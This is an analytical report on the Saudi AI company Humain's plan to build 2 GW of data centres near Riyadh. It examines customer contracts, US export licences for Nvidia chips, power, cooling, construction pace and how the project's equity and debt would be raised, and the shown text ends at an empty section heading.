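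Of the 84 MW that Humain announced in October 2026, 50 MW is for a US customer it has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the target date is June 2027 and that the project is still subject to final agreements. The customer could be one of the American companies xAI, Together AI or Luma, in which case these 50 MW may already be part of a larger figure.

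**The Saudi government and Humain itself.** The Ministry of Commerce uses Humain's cloud for inspections, fraud detection and business registration, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*. Humain plans to expand this cloud to about 35 MW by mid-2027. That nearly matches the remaining 34 MW of the 84 MW: 14 MW due to start in late 2026 and 20 MW reserved for Humain Cloud. A ministry is a creditworthy customer, but government departments often buy cloud services as needed, without committing to a minimum. When Humain uses the computers for its own products, such as Humain Chat, the project's customer is its parent company, so lenders again have to judge Humain's credit.

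Other partnerships announced in 2026 add no capacity to the count. Humain will host models made by Reflection AI, an American start-up, but a purchase of computing power is only "under exploration", according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026). Humain's collaboration with Microsoft initially covers AI models and engineers, according to w.media's *Microsoft and HUMAIN collaborate to advance AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

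### How much of the 2 GW has a paying customer

| Customer | Capacity | Site | Planned start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW or more | Not published | Not published | Framework agreement |
| AWS | Up to 150,000 chips (about 465 MW) | Riyadh | Not published | Announced plan |
| Together AI | 250 MW | Not published | Late 2026 to 2027 | Announced partnership with a revenue share |
| Luma AI | 100 MW | Not published | Originally 2026 | Contracted, according to Amin |
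| Unnamed US company | 50 MW | Not published | June 2027 | Subject to final agreements |
| Humain Cloud, including government | About 35 MW | Not published | Partly running | In use, terms unknown |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW | Oxagon | 2028 | Preliminary framework |

No agreement in the table is publicly known both to require the customer to pay and to cover a site in or near Riyadh. On the public evidence, then, binding contracts cover none of the 2 GW. The actual amount may be higher, since Humain can show lenders unpublished contracts.

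A generous count gives 385 MW, or 19% of 2 GW. This means accepting Amin's word on Luma, treating the Together AI partnership as a firm commitment, including all of Humain Cloud and assuming that everything is in Riyadh. Those 385 MW would be enough for the small first step that 20 billion riyals could pay for. Even if every customer except Nebius signed for its full amount, the total would be about 1.4 GW.

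Some of the 250 MW figures probably refer to the same buildings. MIS is building 250 MW for Humain, Together AI is to get a new 250 MW data centre, and the AMD venture plans up to 250 MW. Techstrong.it reports that Humain's sites in Riyadh and Dammam will together reach 250 MW by early 2027. A lender would ask for a list that matches each contract to a particular building, to avoid counting payments from two customers for the same capacity.

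### Was Humain sold out in 2025?

In August 2025 Amin told Semafor that Humain had sold all the capacity at its existing data centres and at those under construction. He did not disclose the existing capacity or name the buyers. The new sites, in Riyadh and in Dammam on the Gulf coast, were to have up to 100 MW each, and he expected both to open in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). His claim therefore covered up to 200 MW of new capacity, a tenth of 2 GW.

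The claim may have been true in a loose sense, since companies use "sold" for anything from a signed lease to a reservation that the customer can cancel for free. xAI, the likeliest user of the first 50 MW, had only a framework agreement three months later. Humain's newer claim that customers use more than 90% of its AI cloud is better evidence because it concerns machines that are already running. But Humain has not published the size of that cluster. If it is only a few megawatts, high usage is weak evidence that anyone would sign a ten-year contract for hundreds of megawatts.

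### The dispute over demand

*Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal sees three sources of demand. Saudi public bodies must favour cloud computing, and data protection laws encourage them to keep their data in the country. Hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres in new markets instead of building them. AI companies want cheap, plentiful electricity.

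Domestic demand is the most dependable of these, because foreign data centres cannot easily compete for it, but it is too small to fill 2 GW. Alvarez & Marsal notes that Saudi Arabia has 12 watts of data centre capacity per person, against about 50 in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. If the kingdom caught up, its capacity would grow from 467 MW to a little over 1.9 GW across all operators, which is less than Humain's 2 GW alone. Only about 1% of Humain's AI processing customers were in the kingdom in August 2025, according to Semafor. Humain also has to share the domestic market. Microsoft (2026) confirmed that its Saudi data centres would open to customers in November 2026, with local data storage as a main selling point.

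Most of the capacity would therefore have to serve customers abroad, who can choose other countries. Kahn reports a Saudi belief that the kingdom can run AI software for 30% less than the United States because of cheap energy and easier permits and construction. Electricity alone is unlikely to save that much. With 30% overheads, a megawatt of IT load uses about 11,400 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost 3.4 million riyals at 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour and 2.1 million at 5 cents. Debt payments in the example are 10.7 million riyals, so the lower price would cut the combined cost of debt and electricity by about 9%, and free electricity would cut it by 24%. Chips are the largest cost, and Humain buys them from the same suppliers as everyone else.

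The availability of power may matter more than its price. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 48% of Americans strongly opposed new data centres in their area, according to Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop*. Together AI's chief executive, Vipul Prakash, blamed local cancellations and moratoriums for the shortage of capacity in the United States. A company that cannot get a site at home may well accept one in Saudi Arabia at a similar price. But it might leave once American capacity became available, so its contract would need to bind it for the life of the loan.

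War is the main reason to doubt that customers will make long-term commitments. In March 2026 drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS had to move its customers' work to other regions and expected a "prolonged" recovery. Hancock concludes that securing long-term customers could prove a challenge. Together AI signed up nearly six months after the strikes, so the war has not driven every customer away. Its deal is weak evidence of long-term confidence, however, because it pays a share of its revenue and so may lose little if the site stops working.

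Humain also attracts customers by investing in them. Amin says its planned $10 billion venture fund will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employ people in the country. Humain already owns stakes in xAI and Luma, and Aramco has invested in Together AI. Such investments can fill a data centre quickly, and a start-up may need both the money and the chips. But if Humain invests 100 million riyals in a start-up that spends it renting Humain's computers, the project's income is Humain's own money. If the start-up fails, Humain loses both the investment and the rent, just when lenders would be turning to it for help. A careful lender would give such contracts little weight until the customer could pay from its own sales.

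## Obtaining chips, export licences and electricity

Humain cannot charge customers until it has both chips and electricity, even if it already owes debt payments. On the assumptions used above, debt payments on a finished 100 MW data centre are about 24 million riyals a month for the building and 65 million for the chips. A six-month wait for a power connection would therefore cost about 535 million riyals, and the chips would be six months older before Humain could rent them out.

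Lenders guard against this by releasing money in stages. They might pay for the building only once the power company has signed a connection agreement that sets a date, and for the chips only when they are delivered to a building that is ready for them. They would want a supply contract as well as an export licence, because a licence allows Nvidia to sell chips to Humain but does not oblige it to. The grid connection is the cheapest part to secure early, at about 3% of the cost of the chips.

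### How the United States licenses advanced chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. The seller normally applies for an export licence, naming the buyer and the final users. BIS consults other departments, including State and Defense, and can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

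The written rules require a licence to export the most powerful chips to almost any country, but BIS enforces this only for certain country groups. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lists these as D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that are also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, the group for concerns about missile technology, so Humain's chips need licences.

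The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into three tiers and limited the Gulf states' access to AI chips. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before the president visited the region. But older rules still required approval for every sale to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains. BIS promised a replacement rule, but in July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Humain therefore depends on case-by-case decisions and has no published quota to plan around.

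BIS also enforces the requirement against companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* reports that guidance from May 2026 applies it to their subsidiaries in other countries too. The Saudi branch of a Chinese company would therefore need a licence to install its own Nvidia chips in a building rented from Humain.

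American export controls make chips worse collateral because they also cover transfers within a country. A bank that seized GPUs from Humain might need American permission to sell them to another Saudi company. It could sell them more easily in a country such as Germany, but would first have to remove thousands of chips and ship them there.

### What Humain may buy

Humain's one publicly known authorisation dates from 19 November 2025, according to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). It allows Humain to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, received authorisation for the same amount.

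Both approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not describe. It was still "engaging with the companies" about them, so some details may have been undecided when it announced the approvals. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the approvals would not describe the security conditions either.

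An earlier deal suggests what conditions Humain's export licences might contain. When the Biden administration let Microsoft supply advanced AI technology to the UAE in 2024, it required G42 to cut its ties with Chinese technology companies and engineers, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. Lenders would need to read Humain's actual conditions, because a ban on certain customers would shrink the market for its computing capacity, and a breach could stop further chip deliveries.

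At the 3.1 kilowatts per GPU in Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia, 35,000 chips would need about 109 MW, close to Just Security's figure of 100 MW. Humain would need about 18 authorisations of that size to reach 2 GW.

| | Chips | Capacity at 3.1 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia | About 27,000 | 84 MW |
| US authorisation of November 2025 | Up to 35,000 | 109 MW |
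| Together AI partnership | 120,000 | 372 MW |
| AWS plan | Up to 150,000 | 465 MW |
| Humain's three-year plan with Nvidia | Up to 600,000 | 1,860 MW |
| Filling 2 GW | About 640,000 | 2,000 MW |

The average of 3.1 kilowatts per chip covers two models that need very different amounts of power. EconoTimes reports that the first 14 MW of the October plan would hold about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, at 2.3 kilowatts each. The other 70 MW would hold about 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips, at 3.3 kilowatts each. Filling 2 GW would take about 860,000 B300 chips or 600,000 Vera Rubin chips.

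The Vera Rubin chips may also use up the authorisation faster, because it limits total computing power to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s and each Vera Rubin chip is more powerful than a GB300. If the department counted each one as two GB300s, for example, the 21,000 in the October plan would count as 42,000 and exceed the limit. Humain's first cluster of 18,000 chips, which NVIDIA identifies as GB300s, and the 6,000 B300s would together use about 24,000 of the 35,000, leaving too little for the Vera Rubin chips even if each counted as one GB300.

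Humain may have more permission than the public record shows, because BIS does not normally publish individual licences. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that chips made by AMD, another American company, were running in Saudi Arabia by 31 August 2026. Those chips may fall under the same allowance, since it covers equivalents, or under a separate licence. A lender still could not assume that permission exists for the 120,000 chips in the Together AI deal, which is more than three times the known limit.

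On the day of the authorisation, Humain announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years, the largest figure in the table. Some of these would go to data centres in the United States, where they need no export licence, but Humain did not say how many. The October plan, eleven months later, covered less than 5% of that number. According to EconoTimes, Humain did not say whether the 84 MW counts towards its earlier targets.

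Just Security reports that Humain received some Blackwell chips in December 2025, within weeks of the approval. G42 waited longer, as the first batch of advanced American chips under the UAE's agreement arrived only in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

### The UAE's better terms

Two months later, on 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes many of America's closest allies. This put the UAE well ahead of Saudi Arabia, which does not have A:5 status. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, links the change to the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy towards Iran.

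Despite the UAE's A:5 status, BIS still requires a licence to export chips there, but it exempts a list of approved buyers. According to the Federal Register, these are the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies", a term the rule does not define, or apply for a new approval. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Department must decide within 30 days.

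Morgan Lewis expects the rule to be the template for other Gulf countries. Under the same terms, Saudi ministries could import chips freely but Humain could not, because the exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned companies. Humain would need its own place on the list, and the US government might ask for American ownership in return, as it did with G42. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, an advisory firm, told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for such an arrangement. Aramco's purchase in November did not help, because it left Humain wholly owned by Saudi state-backed investors.

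Humain could lose customers to the UAE until Saudi Arabia gets similar export terms. Amazon and xAI, which Humain lists as partners, can now ship as many Nvidia chips to the UAE as they can buy, while each shipment to Saudi Arabia still needs permission. A company that wants Gulf capacity quickly therefore has good reason to choose Abu Dhabi. Humain could offset this by charging less or by obtaining a licence for a particular building in advance.

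### The security dispute

American critics of the exports worry first about diversion, in which a buyer resells or smuggles chips to China, which cannot legally buy the best ones. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cites a source who said that organised smuggling to China had passed through Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. CEPA argues that the agency that enforces the export rules is understaffed and underfunded. However, inspectors can count the chips in a known data centre, and it would be difficult to move thousands of them out unnoticed.

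Remote access is harder to detect. A Chinese company can rent chips over the internet, perhaps through a subsidiary or a reseller, without possessing them. Just Security points out that the United States had limited such access in the UAE through conditions in export licences, so the limits disappeared for buyers who no longer need licences. It also warns that American officials will be less able to stop the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained AI model. Both points suggest that Washington may be slow to give up case-by-case licensing, which it still uses for Saudi Arabia.

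The case for exporting chips rests largely on competition with China. According to Reuters, Trump administration officials argue that blanket restrictions push allies towards Chinese suppliers. The Commerce Department presents the approvals as a way to "promote continued American AI dominance". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as a regulatory precedent for AI deals with other countries.

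The strength of that case depends on whether Chinese companies could replace Nvidia. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States can supply high-end chips at scale, because export controls on chipmaking tools limit what Chinese factories can produce. If so, Saudi Arabia has nowhere else to buy hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and Washington can demand strict conditions without losing the sale. The threat of a Chinese alternative is more credible for smaller orders and less demanding work.

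The dispute matters to lenders because a future administration could settle it differently. A loan for the building might last 15 years, during which Humain would replace the chips two or three times and need a new licence each time. Lenders can reduce the risk by funding only chip shipments that already have a licence. They can do little about the later replacements except require Humain to repay the building loan faster or find tenants who could use the space without the newest American chips.

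### Power stations, grid connections and tariffs

Data centres with 2 GW of IT load and 30% overheads would draw 2.6 GW, or about 22.8 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 5% of the electricity Saudi Arabia generates. The kingdom could supply that, but it would need new power stations or spare capacity at existing ones. Solar panels there produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a solar-only supply would need more than 10 GW of panels and enough batteries to run the data centres through the night. Gas plants would be a simpler source of steady power.

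The electricity also has to reach the site through high-voltage lines and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage for the data centre. Large transformers can take years to obtain, and adding workers cannot make up for a missing one. Nexithon Technologies argues that Saudi Arabia is short of "power connections that arrive on time" rather than announcements about chips, and reads Infra's grid loan as a bet that connections will become the bottleneck. The bet is fairly safe, because Humain can start using an idle connection later.

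The UAE gives a rough guide to timing. Before the war with Iran, connecting a 100 MW data centre there took about 22 months on average, slightly less than in the United States, according to a model that Just Security cites. In the same model, a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance would together probably push returns in the UAE below those in the United States. According to Hancock, Humain told Bloomberg in September 2026 that the war had not affected its timetable.

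Humain has not published the price it pays for electricity. Under Saudi Arabia's 2018 tariffs, industrial users paid 18 halalas (4.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, while large commercial users paid 30 halalas (8 cents) for most of their consumption. At 2 GW, the annual bill would be about 4.1 billion riyals at the industrial rate and 6.8 billion at the commercial rate. Humain would therefore save about 2.7 billion riyals a year if the regulator classed it as an industrial user rather than a large commercial one.

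A rise in the electricity tariff would hurt Humain mainly where it sells computing power at a fixed price. A 10-halala rise would cost it about 1.1 million riyals per megawatt a year on such a contract. That is about a tenth of its debt payments in the earlier example, enough to matter to lenders if the project had little income to spare. They would want a long-term electricity price or a clause that passes increases on to the customer.

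### Cooling in the Riyadh heat

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In a cool climate, outside air can carry much of that heat away, but summer afternoons in Riyadh often exceed 43°C, so data centres there need chillers. These work like large refrigerators and use the most electricity in the hottest weather, when air conditioning also pushes the city's demand to its peak.

The grid connection has to cover demand in the hottest hour, so average figures can overstate how much computing it can support. If cooling and other overheads add 20% to the computers' power use over a year but 40% on the hottest afternoon, a 1 GW connection can support only about 710 MW of computers, compared with 830 MW based on the average. The 120 MW difference is more than the chips Humain is known to be authorised to receive would use.

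Newer AI servers help because they pump liquid directly over the chips. In some designs the liquid can be 40°C or more and still cool the chips, so outside air can cool it for much of the year. On a 45°C afternoon the air is hotter than the liquid, and chillers are needed.

Evaporative cooling would use less electricity and works well in dry air, but removing 2 GW of heat by evaporation alone would take about 70,000 cubic metres of water a day. Riyadh gets much of its water from desalination plants on the Gulf coast, hundreds of kilometres away, so a data centre there that relied on evaporation would depend on another long supply line.

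### Al Sa'ad and Oxagon

Construction began in March 2026 at Al Sa'ad, Humain's 24 square kilometre campus east of Riyadh, and Humain expects the first phase to deliver 1 GW in 2027 or earlier, according to Middle East AI News.

The contracts are for much less than the promised capacity. Humain was still inviting bids for its 100 MW facility there, a tenth of what was promised, when MEED reported the tender on 16 October 2026. That left less than 15 months to choose a contractor, complete the design and build the facility by the end of 2027. MIS has a 12-month contract for its first 50 MW, so a contractor appointed at the start of 2027 might just finish 100 MW in time. If the work took 22 months, the pre-war average in the UAE, it would finish in late 2028.

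Other contracts do not close the gap. Even if the 250 MW awarded to MIS were all at Al Sa'ad and Humain used the option to expand the tendered facility to 200 MW, the total would be 450 MW. Humain had ordered only 50 MW of MIS's share by October.

The 1 GW claim is easier to believe if it refers to power supply rather than installed computers. With the connections that Infra is financing, Humain could have a 1 GW supply at a site by the end of 2027 but only a few hundred megawatts of computers there. A lender would value power supply and installed computers very differently, because only the computers earn rent from customers.

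Saudi Arabia's record makes the full 2 GW look even more distant. Hancock reports that the country's data centre capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, which is less than 100 MW a year for all operators combined. At that pace, Humain would need more than 20 years to build 2 GW. To finish by the end of 2030, it would have to add about 500 MW a year, more than the kingdom's total capacity in early 2026. American and Chinese companies have built that fast, but Humain has not yet shown that it can.

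The data centre project at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, is already behind its original timetable. When DataVolt signed its agreement with Neom, the development that includes Oxagon, in February 2025, the two expected a first phase of 1.5 GW to be running by 2028. By September 2026, Humain and DataVolt were promising 100 MW in 2028, as part of a 360 MW phase, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The planned capacity of the whole campus was now 1.5 GW.

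The site does have advantages over Riyadh: land already zoned for industry, undersea cables to Europe and Africa, and a seaside location that could provide cooling water.

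## Raising the shareholders' money

Buildings, chips and grid connections cost money long before customers pay rent, and lenders normally expect the owners to spend their share first. The first 250 MW would cost about 19.8 billion riyals at the prices above. If the owners' share were 30%, they would put in 5.9 billion, enough for two thirds of the building contract. If they spent that share first and the project collapsed after 5 billion riyals of spending, the lenders would lose nothing.

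Some lenders agree to split each invoice with the owners, paying 70 riyals for every 30 the owners pay. In the same collapse, these lenders would have 3.5 billion riyals tied up in an unfinished building. They usually accept this only if a bank or a strong parent company guarantees the owners' unpaid share. Owners prefer to pay late because they can use the money elsewhere in the meantime. Lenders want them to pay early partly because an owner with nothing at stake can walk away when costs rise.

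### How the split changes risk and return

Suppose a data centre costs 10 billion riyals and earns 1 billion a year after running costs. If the owners pay the whole cost themselves, their return is 10%. If they borrow 7 billion at 6%, they pay 420 million a year in interest and keep 580 million, a 19.3% return on their own 3 billion. The owners' return is *r* + (*D*/*E*) × (*r* − *i*), where *r* is the project's return, *i* the interest rate, *D* the debt and *E* the equity. Borrowing raises the owners' return when the project's return is above the interest rate and lowers it when the project's return is below it.

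| Debt share | Owners' return as planned | Owners' return if income halves | Fall in income that leaves nothing after interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 5% | 100% |
| 50% | 14% | 4% | 70% |
| 70% | 19.3% | 2.7% | 58% |
| 80% | 26% | 1% | 52% |

The table leaves out repayment of the loan principal, so the real margin for error is smaller. It is smallest for chips, because Humain would have to repay the loans for them within about five years. Lenders also tend to want shareholders to fund a larger share of the cost of chips than of buildings. If they lent 80% of the cost of the buildings and 60% of the cost of the chips, shareholders would have to provide about 50 billion of the 163 billion riyals needed for 2 GW, or 31%.

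### What Amin's "30-70" goal refers to

In *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, Martin (2026) asked Amin how much external financing Humain had raised. Amin gave no amount, but said his goal was "30% shareholder financing and 70% third party" and that Humain was getting close to it. This ratio looks similar to the earlier one, but it divides financing between shareholders and third parties rather than between equity and debt.

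The 30% comes from Humain's shareholders, now PIF and Aramco. The 70% comes from everyone else and can include equity as well as loans, since Amin spoke in the same interview of third-party "debt and equity". For example, if the shareholders put in 30 million riyals, an outside investor bought 15 million of equity in a data centre and banks lent 55 million, Humain would meet the goal with only 55% debt. Amin left open whether the ratio applies to the whole company or only to its data centres.

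"Getting close" is hard to reconcile with the public record unless plans count as money raised. Humain says it invested $3 billion in xAI alone, and most of that probably came from PIF. If the ratio covers the whole company, $3 billion from shareholders requires $7 billion from third parties. The main outside sums known in September were $3 billion from the American investment firm Blackstone, a planned fund of $2.5 billion and Infra's framework of up to $1.2 billion, for a total of up to $6.7 billion. But the fund did not yet exist, and Infra's terms were non-binding, as MEA Tech Watch's *HUMAIN, Infra announce $1.2bn AI projects funding plan* (2026) reported. The claim that Blackstone's money was committed came from Amin.

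Amin also told Martin that data centres cost $11 million to $12 million per megawatt on average and that Humain had announced a plan for 3 GW. At that price, 3 GW would cost $33 billion to $36 billion, and the shareholders' 30% would be $10 billion to $11 billion. His figure is only slightly above what Humain pays for a building without chips, so it fits the part of the business in which, he said, hyperscalers buy their own GPUs. Where Humain buys the chips, the shareholders would have to contribute roughly twice as much.

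### PIF

PIF has not published how much it has put into Humain. It now wants its companies to rely less on its money. In its 2026–2030 strategy, published in August, PIF (2026) says it expects them to pay for expansion from "a broad mix of funding sources", including PIF's equity, retained profits and private investment. A company as young as Humain is unlikely to have much retained profit, so it has to rely mainly on PIF and private investors.

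The change follows a decline in PIF's available cash. Its reserves had fallen to about $15 billion by late 2024, and that December its board approved spending cuts of at least 20% across its companies, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Public Investment Fund Strategy Shift 2026*. Aramco then cut its 2025 dividend by about a third, which cost PIF at least $6 billion. PIF's assets fell by $10 billion in 2025, to around $900 billion, their first fall this decade, according to Semafor's *PIF's assets shrink by $10 billion* (2026).

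PIF is still far from broke. Its profit rose to 65.2 billion riyals in 2025 from 25.8 billion the year before, according to MEED's *PIF’s 2025 results back 2026-30 strategy shift* (2026), and it raised $7 billion from bonds in May 2026. But the borrowings of PIF and the companies it controls grew by 27% in 2025, to 725 billion riyals. PIF could probably find 5.9 billion riyals for Humain's first 250 MW, but Humain has to compete for that money with airlines, resorts and housing.

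PIF has also shown that it will stop funding a company. It pulled out of LIV Golf, a professional golf tour, after spending around $5 billion (Martin, 2026, *Saudi wealth fund takes its capital pitch to Wall Street*). It also sharply scaled back Neom after spending $64 billion there. Humain matters more to the government's plans than golf does, but lenders would still want PIF to sign a promise to pay a stated sum into the project company, and no such promise is public.

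### Aramco's 49% stake

Aramco and PIF, Humain's two shareholders, signed a non-binding term sheet in October 2025 and closed the deal on 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Aramco is to contribute about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026. The cash goes to Humain, according to the press release reproduced by Abdel Azim, so it adds to what Humain can spend. If Aramco had bought existing shares from PIF, the cash would have gone to PIF instead. Aramco and Humain have not published how much of the money Humain had received by early December.

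Aramco is also contributing AI, computing and digital assets. The closing announcement did not list them, but Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* reported in 2025 that Aramco's AI assets included Aramco Digital and a data centre with 19,000 chips from Groq, an American chip designer. The contributed assets may bring Humain income and customers, but it cannot use them to pay for construction.

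The cash could pay for the Riyadh data centres, but the announcement does not reserve it for them, and Humain has many other uses for it. In February 2026 it bought a controlling stake in ai.io, a sports technology company, as HUMAIN (2026) announced. In August it invested in MOZN, a Saudi company whose software detects financial crime, according to Wamda's *Saudi AI firm MOZN secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026). The planned $10 billion venture fund would be a much larger use of the cash. Supplying a tenth of the fund would take 3.75 billion riyals, almost all that would be left of Aramco's cash after the owners' share of the first 250 MW.

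Amin would rather spend Humain's own money on acquisitions and AI applications, with outsiders supplying much of the money for infrastructure. "I want to allocate most of our capital around the strategic investments," he told The Information. That makes sense for Humain, but a lender to the data centres wants Humain's capital committed to them. It would probably insist that Humain move the equity into the project company, where Humain could not spend it on anything else.

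The xAI stake, now shares in SpaceX, could also become a source of equity. Humain could sell the shares or borrow against them if its agreements allow. At cost, they are worth slightly more than Aramco's cash contribution.

### Whether Aramco counts as an outside investor

Aramco supplies cash that PIF might otherwise have had to find, so for PIF's budget it is largely an outside investor. But PIF owns 16% of Aramco, according to World Finance's *Saudi cuts spark global ripples*. PIF's economic interest in Humain has therefore fallen from 100% to about 59%, which is the 51% it holds directly plus 16% of Aramco's 49%.

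Very little of the money is new to the Saudi state as a whole. Business Standard's *Saudi Aramco Q3 net profit rises 35% on higher oil prices* (2026) describes Aramco as majority state-owned. Any cash Aramco puts into Humain is money it cannot pay to the government and PIF as dividends. The investment is also weak evidence that Humain is a good business. A private investor would put in $2.6 billion only if it expected to earn the money back, but Aramco and PIF answer to a government that also has other reasons for wanting Humain to succeed.

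Lenders would still prefer to have Aramco as an owner. It generated $28.2 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026), so its contribution to Humain equals about nine days of free cash flow at that rate. It has private shareholders and publishes quarterly accounts, which exposes the investment to some scrutiny. Aramco also plans to use Humain's infrastructure in its own operations, and a long contract from Aramco might do more than its cash to help Humain borrow. But both owners depend on oil, so a long fall in Saudi oil income could leave them short of money for Humain at the same time.

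### Investors in particular data centres

Humain plans a $2.5 billion fund, with money from Saudi and foreign investors, for the 250 MW of data centres that MIS is building. BSF Capital, a Riyadh investment bank, would manage it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Middle East AI News. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and Amin has confirmed the plan for a fund but not its size.

BSF Capital cannot approach investors until the Capital Market Authority, the Saudi financial regulator, approves the fund. In early September, Bloomberg's sources expected approval to take two to three months, until November or early December. No approval had been made public by then, so BSF Capital is still only hoping to raise the money.

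Money from the fund would be more useful to the data centres than the same amount of general equity, because Humain could not spend it on acquisitions. But some of MIS's 250 MW may be in Dammam, and the fund's split between debt and equity is unknown. If 30% were equity, the fund would provide 2.8 billion riyals of equity, about half of the owners' share of the cost of 250 MW with chips.

In October 2025 Humain and AirTrunk, an Australian data centre developer, announced a partnership to finance, build and run data centres across Saudi Arabia. Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund own AirTrunk. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) reports an initial investment of about $3 billion.

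In his interview eleven months later, Amin said Blackstone had "committed" $3 billion. The original announcement was less firm. It said the companies would work together to "develop a long-term partnership", and it is not clear that the whole $3 billion would come from AirTrunk's side. No site or signed investment contract has been made public, so the $3 billion is best treated as an announced plan. At Saudi prices, it would pay for about 300 MW of data centre buildings, excluding chips, and some or all of them could be outside Riyadh.

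AMD and Cisco are both putting cash into their joint venture with Humain, according to The Information, but the amounts are not public. The venture can spend this money only on its own data centres, so the cash would help with the Riyadh package only if the package included them. AMD and Cisco are also suppliers. If AMD invested 100 million riyals and the venture spent 80 million of it on AMD's chips, most of the cash would go back to AMD. Humain would still get the chips, but the investment would be weaker evidence that the data centre can make a profit.

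### The stock market listing

Amin wants to list Humain in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. *HUMAIN prepares to go public* (Martin, 2026) reports that he was still hiring a team to prepare for the listing in September 2026. That month, Arab News noted that Humain had not announced a definite timetable or size for the offering.

A listing brings Humain money only if it issues new shares, which would dilute PIF's narrow majority. If Humain were worth 40 billion riyals and sold 10 billion riyals of new shares, PIF's stake would fall from 51% to about 41%, unless PIF bought some of them. The state could keep control through Aramco's stake.

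Kurt Davis of Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a listing would provide permanent capital and audited accounts, which would make Humain's debt cheaper. He also saw a problem with the timing, because in 2029 Humain would be asking the public to invest before it had done most of its construction spending. A listing that year would also come too late to supply the money owners must put in alongside a loan signed in 2026 or 2027, though it could help to refinance the loan.

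The date may slip, too. In October 2025 PIF slowed work on several planned share sales in Riyadh, partly because of weak market sentiment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi Wealth Fund Said to Slow Pace of Work* (2025). These included sales of shares in ports and district cooling businesses, which are much easier to value than Humain.

### How much is available for Riyadh

| Source | Amount | Status in early December 2026 | Use for the Riyadh data centres |
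|---|---|---|---|
| PIF | Not published | Earlier funding paid; no public promise of more | Possible, but other businesses need it too |
| Aramco | 9.9 billion riyals, plus assets | Deal closed; cash due during 2026 | Possible, but other businesses need it too |
| BSF Capital fund | 9.4 billion riyals of debt and equity | Hoped for; no approval publicly known | Data centres only, perhaps partly in Dammam |
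| AirTrunk | About 11 billion riyals | Announced; committed, according to Amin | Data centres only, sites not named |
| AMD and Cisco | Not published | Investing, amounts paid unknown | Only through their joint venture |
| Stock market listing | Not published | Hoped for by 2029 | Too late for the first phase |

Aramco's cash is the only new money in the table with a known amount and a completed deal. It would cover the owners' 5.9 billion riyal share of the first 250 MW, unless Humain spent it elsewhere first. For 2 GW, the owners' 30% share would be about 49 billion riyals, five times what Aramco is paying. If PIF and Aramco made up the difference in proportion to their stakes, PIF would have to contribute about 20 billion riyals, more than a third of the cash it held in late 2024.

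### Financial discipline or access to American chips

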